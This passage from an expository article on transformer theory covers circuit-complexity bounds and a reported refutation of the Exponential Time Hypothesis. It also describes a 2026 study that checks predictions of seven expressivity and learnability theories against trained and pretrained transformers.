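gates. If k is 5 and δ is 1/500, the exponent is 1.008, and the 500 rounds still have constant depth. So if TC0 equals NC1, constant-depth threshold circuits can solve the shuffle with fewer than n^1.01 gates on long inputs. Anyone who proves that they need at least n^1.01 gates at every constant depth has separated the classes.

Under the best bounds that Chen and colleagues cite, depth-d circuits for certain problems need n^(1+c^(−d)) wires, for a constant c greater than 1. But c^(−d) shrinks toward zero as the depth grows, so the bounds give no fixed exponent above 1 that holds for all depths.

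Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but similar expectations have recently proved wrong. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his estimate of the chance that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and put it at 96% after the proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

The problem 3-SAT asks whether one can set the variables of a certain kind of Boolean formula so that the formula becomes true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that every algorithm for it takes time at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each clause may contain k variables instead of three. It stated that for large k no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential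 Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time of about

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

which refutes both hypotheses.

SETH had supported the belief that attention needs quadratic time. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues in 2022, and Josh Alman and Zhao Song in 2023, used it to argue that no algorithm can compute attention, or even approximate it well when the scores may be large, much faster than by comparing all pairs of positions. In 2024, Alman and Hantao Yu argued from SETH or a related conjecture that transformers can do some tasks that no substantially faster architecture can.

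The related conjecture concerns the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any two of n lists of 0s and 1s never have a 1 in the same place. SETH implied that this takes roughly n² steps. The conjecture has lost that support but may still be true, and arguments that assume it are as strong as before. All of these arguments concern how fast a computer can evaluate attention, whereas the logical characterizations concern which languages attention can recognize. None of the limits in the table relied on ETH or SETH.

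ETH also implied that solving 3-SAT in general takes exponentially many tokens of written reasoning, because about t² steps are enough for a computer to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens. Since a transformer can also simulate a Turing machine, it can now solve 3-SAT with a number of tokens that grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn). This changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries all assignments on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer.

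The EXPSPACE result about verifying masked unique-hard-attention transformers depends on the space hierarchy theorem, not on either hypothesis. The theorem's proof constructs a machine that uses extra memory to simulate every machine with less memory and then gives a different answer. Some problems therefore require exponential memory, and using that much memory takes at least exponential time, however fast 3-SAT algorithms become. Bergsträßer and colleagues also remark that no algorithm can decide emptiness in less than doubly exponential time, but this claim relies on unproved assumptions.

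The refutation slightly improves the known upper bounds for problems in NEXPTIME, such as emptiness for fixed-precision softmax transformers. According to Computational Complexity, an ordinary machine can now simulate T steps of a nondeterministic one in time

2^(O(T · (log log T)³ / √(log T))).

For these problems, T is exponential in the size of the model, so the time remains doubly exponential.

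## Do the theories predict what trained transformers learn?

The theorems establish which tasks a transformer can solve with some set of weights, but not whether training finds those weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating what transformers can solve to what they learn through training a central challenge for the field. In October 2026, Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson published *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, which applies seven theories to the same set of tasks and checks their predictions against trained models.

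### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Tasks it counts as easy |
|---|---|---|
| star-free | each head copies from one earlier position | star-free languages |
| AC0 | the same, but heads may also attend to later positions | problems in AC0 |
| TC0 | threshold circuits simulate softmax attention | problems in TC0 |
| C-RASP | heads only count earlier positions | tasks with a C-RASP program |
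| MPC (massively parallel computation) | machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds | tasks that take a fixed number of rounds |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | later positions receive a short summary of the earlier ones and a few copied tokens | tasks for which a summary and a number of tokens of fixed size are enough |
| sensitivity | concerns what training can find, not what weights can express | tasks in which flipping one input bit rarely changes the answer |

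This treats each theory as if it were an exact characterization. For an upper bound such as TC0, calling a task "easy" means only that the theorem does not rule it out. MPC and BAPO limit communication between positions but allow any amount of computation at a single position.

The tasks come from seven families:

- functions of all the bits, including MAJORITY and PARITY
- looking up the symbols at given positions, and combining two or three of them
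- functions of two or three fixed positions that the model has to discover
- binary addition
- balanced brackets, with one or two types and limited or unlimited nesting
- induction, which means finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it, one to three times in a row
- questions about graphs, such as whether a list of links contains a given link

In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested four-layer transformers on inputs of the same size, from 8 to 256. In the second, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 designs (three model sizes, each with nine ways of handling position). In the third, they gave five pretrained language models a description of each task and three solved examples. They switched reasoning off and used sizes up to 128.

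They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, and counted a task as solved at 90%. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, that threshold is 95% correct. The best run had to reach the threshold at the largest size, and in the second experiment a single trained model had to reach it at every size.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
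|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| predicting failure on every task | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Predicting failure on every task (last row) would score higher than TC0 in all three experiments, and higher than every theory on the pretrained models. C-RASP clearly beats this baseline on the small transformers, but there are few tasks, and many are closely related.

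The theories predicted failure more reliably than success. In the first experiment, the seven theories together were right in 34 of their 40 predictions that a task is hard, and in 47 of their 83 predictions that a task is easy. For example, binary addition is in AC0, but the small transformers learned it only for short numbers.

### Successes that some theories rule out

Small transformers learned MAJORITY and solved it on inputs eight times as long as those in training. This contradicts the star-free, AC0 and BAPO predictions. A shortcut is unlikely to explain the result, because a model that read only half the bits of a long random string would get the majority right about 75% of the time. Softmax heads can average over many positions, an ability these theories leave out.

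Induction with one step is the corresponding problem for C-RASP. In the string cabdc, the previous c is at the start, so the answer is a. Small transformers learned this task, and 5 of the 27 designs generalized to length 256. But Altabaa and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can do it. Their proof starts from a language that C-RASP cannot define, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, had shown: the strings over a, b and e that contain two b's with nothing but e's between them. Now replace every a by qa, every b by qb and every e by ee. The string beb becomes

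qb ee qb.

At the second q, induction finds the previous q and returns the b after it. A C-RASP program for induction could therefore detect two b's separated only by e's, which no C-RASP program can do.

Altabaa and colleagues attribute this failure to C-RASP's lack of content-dependent attention, meaning attention that depends on how well a query matches a key. That may not be the main obstacle here. The experiment used only four symbols, so a C-RASP program could keep a separate count for each, but it cannot determine which match came last.

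The random test strings also made the task easier than it sounds. No symbol appeared twice in a row, and about 97% of the time the current symbol had last appeared within the previous ten positions. A C-RASP program that can inspect a fixed window of recent positions would therefore pass the 90% threshold. The result is evidence against plain C-RASP, but not necessarily against the versions with positional operations.

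### A lookup that takes exponentially many counts

The case for content-dependent attention is stronger on a different task. The input lists 2^m pairs, each with an m-bit key and a value of +1 or −1, then repeats one of the keys. The model has to output that key's value.

When a C-RASP program reaches the final key, all it has retained about the list is its counts. If two different lists led to the same counts, the program would give the same answer for both, even for a key whose value differs. With L = 2^m pairs there are 2^L possible lists, while s counts between 0 and L can take at most (L + 1)^s combinations of values. The program therefore needs at least

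L / log₂(L + 1)

counts. For 20-bit keys, this is more than 52,000.

A single softmax head can do the same task with vectors of length m + 2, or 22 for 20-bit keys. Its scores measure how many bits of each key match the query, and each mismatched bit divides the attention weight by 3m. For m = 3, if the matching key has weight 1, the three keys with one wrong bit have weight 1/9 each, and all seven wrong keys together have about 0.37. The matching value therefore determines the sign of the sum. (The query also attends to itself, but it contributes a value of zero.)

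This result is compatible with the exact match between C-RASP and a certain type of transformer, because that match does not limit the size of the program. But the result does mean that any translation of transformers into C-RASP can produce exponentially larger programs. However, the theorem compares the number of counts with the length of the vectors. Each pair is a single token here, so the vocabulary also grows exponentially, as would an ordinary embedding table.

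Altabaa and colleagues trained models on this task with keys of two to six bits. Softmax models were 100% accurate at every key length. Models whose heads had to attend equally to all earlier positions fell to about 55% at six bits, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The larger of these models probably failed more because it was difficult to train than because of the theorem's limit, since 64 counts are enough for six-bit keys and its vectors had length 256.

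### C-RASP as a predictor of length generalization

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect transformers that learn a C-RASP task on short inputs to solve it on longer ones too. They study an idealized learner that, for each n, selects a transformer that can read n tokens and is correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens. The selected transformer must be nearly as simple as possible, as measured by the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the extent to which attention depends on position alone.

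If a C-RASP program can solve the task, this learner's choices are correct on all inputs of up to n tokens once n is large enough. The penalty for complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects that algorithm once the training inputs include that length. The theorem also covers C-RASP programs that use a position's number modulo a constant or inspect a fixed window of recent positions.

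Some tasks have no such program. One is copying an arbitrary string of N bits, which requires passing N bits from the first half of the input to the second. On an input of 2N symbols, these transformers can pass only on the order of log N bits between the halves, because each head can collect only totals over a fixed number of groups of positions. PARITY also has no such program, and neither does the simple language in which the last symbol other than e is b.

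Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, 13 of which have a program. The models generalized to the longer inputs on those 13 languages and failed to on the other four. The results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the theory. For example, models could copy longer strings only when no symbol repeated. For the regular languages, a test string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position, so guessing would almost never pass. However, the researchers chose training settings based on performance at lengths up to 100, so the choice of settings already reflected some performance beyond the training lengths.

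Li and Cotterell's findings on fixed-precision transformers support the same conclusion. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) makes the prediction more precise for regular languages. It gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the language. One example compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. The two languages look almost alike, but length generalization differs sharply between them.

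Counting helps explain the difference. Let the height be the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In the first language, every step down to −1 must lead to a step down to −2 before the height returns to zero, so a program can compare how often each has happened. In the second, a step up to 1 need not lead to a step up to 2. The valid string aabbaabb and the invalid string abaababb both step up to 1 twice and to 2 twice, so comparing these counts cannot distinguish them.

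Huang and colleagues' guarantee has large gaps. The theorem assumes a learner that knows the right answer to every short input and finds a nearly optimal solution, whereas real training uses samples and gradual adjustments. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which generalization begins, and Yang and colleagues showed that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general. They also observe that real models generalize only partially and their performance eventually declines on longer inputs.

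Zetzsche and colleagues point out a resulting paradox. C-RASP can define a bounded version of PARITY, such as a program that tests whether the number of 1s is an odd number up to 999. The theory predicts eventual success on this version but offers no such guarantee for PARITY, even though the two tasks are identical on strings of up to 1,000 bits. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* moves toward practical statements by bounding the number of examples a larger transformer needs to learn a given C-RASP program.

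### Why PARITY is hard to learn

In the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, transformers failed on PARITY even with eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, and the largest training set contained each about 256 times, yet accuracy on the training data was only 50% to 59%. Limited expressivity cannot explain this, since one attention head could compute the share of 1s and a feed-forward network could store the answer for each of the nine possible counts. The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP theories correctly predicted the failure, but for a reason that does not apply to strings this short.

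*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers a better candidate explanation. It defines a function's average sensitivity as the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For 100-bit strings, the average sensitivity is 100 for PARITY, about 8 for MAJORITY, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

One bit hardly changes a softmax average, so a transformer that computes PARITY has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a vector by its spread, which is small when the entries are almost equal. But a slight change to the weights can make the entries less equal and remove most of the amplification. Hahn and Rofin prove that on long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes PARITY makes it, on average, at least about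 as inaccurate as always answering 0, where the right answers are +1 and −1.

The weights that solve PARITY are therefore isolated points that gradual training is unlikely to reach. Even if training comes close, the remaining error makes the model perform poorly on longer strings. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this account by linking functions that combine more bits to a more sharply curved training loss.

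Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and then slightly perturbed the weights. For PARITY, the resulting damage grew steadily with length. For MAJORITY and two other functions, the damage was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When the model could output the parity after each bit, the damage stayed small even at about 300 bits, because each new answer depends only on the previous one and the next bit.

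In these experiments, some transformers did learn PARITY at a fixed length, including in 39 training runs at 25 bits. The failure at eight bits must therefore depend partly on the comparison's training setup, which stopped after 2,048 steps. Hahn and Rofin's theorem is limited to very long inputs and transformers without causal masking, and it describes the solutions rather than how training reaches them.

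Low sensitivity does not guarantee that a transformer will learn a function, either. Small transformers at least occasionally learned the parity of two or three fixed positions, but they did not learn the parity of positions named in the input, although both functions have low sensitivity.

### Pretrained models with and without reasoning

Without reasoning, the pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task at the largest size: checking whether all bits are 1 and checking whether a link appears in a list. On MAJORITY and on looking up a symbol by its position, they sometimes succeeded with short inputs but failed on long ones, although small transformers trained for these tasks learned both. Tokenization, training data and the many other tasks a language model learns may contribute to this difference, and none of the seven theories includes them.

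Altabaa and colleagues then let GPT-5 reason before answering. It solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including PARITY, but not balanced brackets, binary addition, or checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. The bracket results may reflect the unusual answer format, which required a list of every legal next symbol after each part of the string. GPT-5 ran out of tokens in 3% to 25% of its addition answers, depending on the format.

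The five models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may understate what current models can do without written reasoning. In the arithmetic tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.2 when neither used written reasoning.

### From predictions to guarantees

A proof that transformers of a given type cannot express a behavior rules out that behavior regardless of training, but only for real models of that type. For example, a guarantee based on hard attention would have wrongly ruled out MAJORITY.

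A proof that transformers can express a behavior does not guarantee that a trained model will learn it. For example, a developer might want a small transformer to reject badly nested code. Brackets with limited nesting are easy according to every applicable theory, and small transformers did learn them at each size they were trained on, but none of the 27 designs generalized to the longest inputs. With unlimited nesting and one type of bracket, a single design generalized to the longest inputs, in one of its five runs. That design had no position encodings and used a start symbol, as in the construction that compiles C-RASP programs into transformers.

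A theory's correct prediction of failure is weak evidence for a guarantee if the failure has a different cause from the one the theory gives. Small transformers could not learn to check whether a link appears in a list, as C-RASP predicts. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labeled every link during training as a match or not. With these changes, the same kind of transformer learned the task at every size except 128, where its best score was 87%, and one design generalized from 32 links to 256, so the original failure was not a limit of the architecture.
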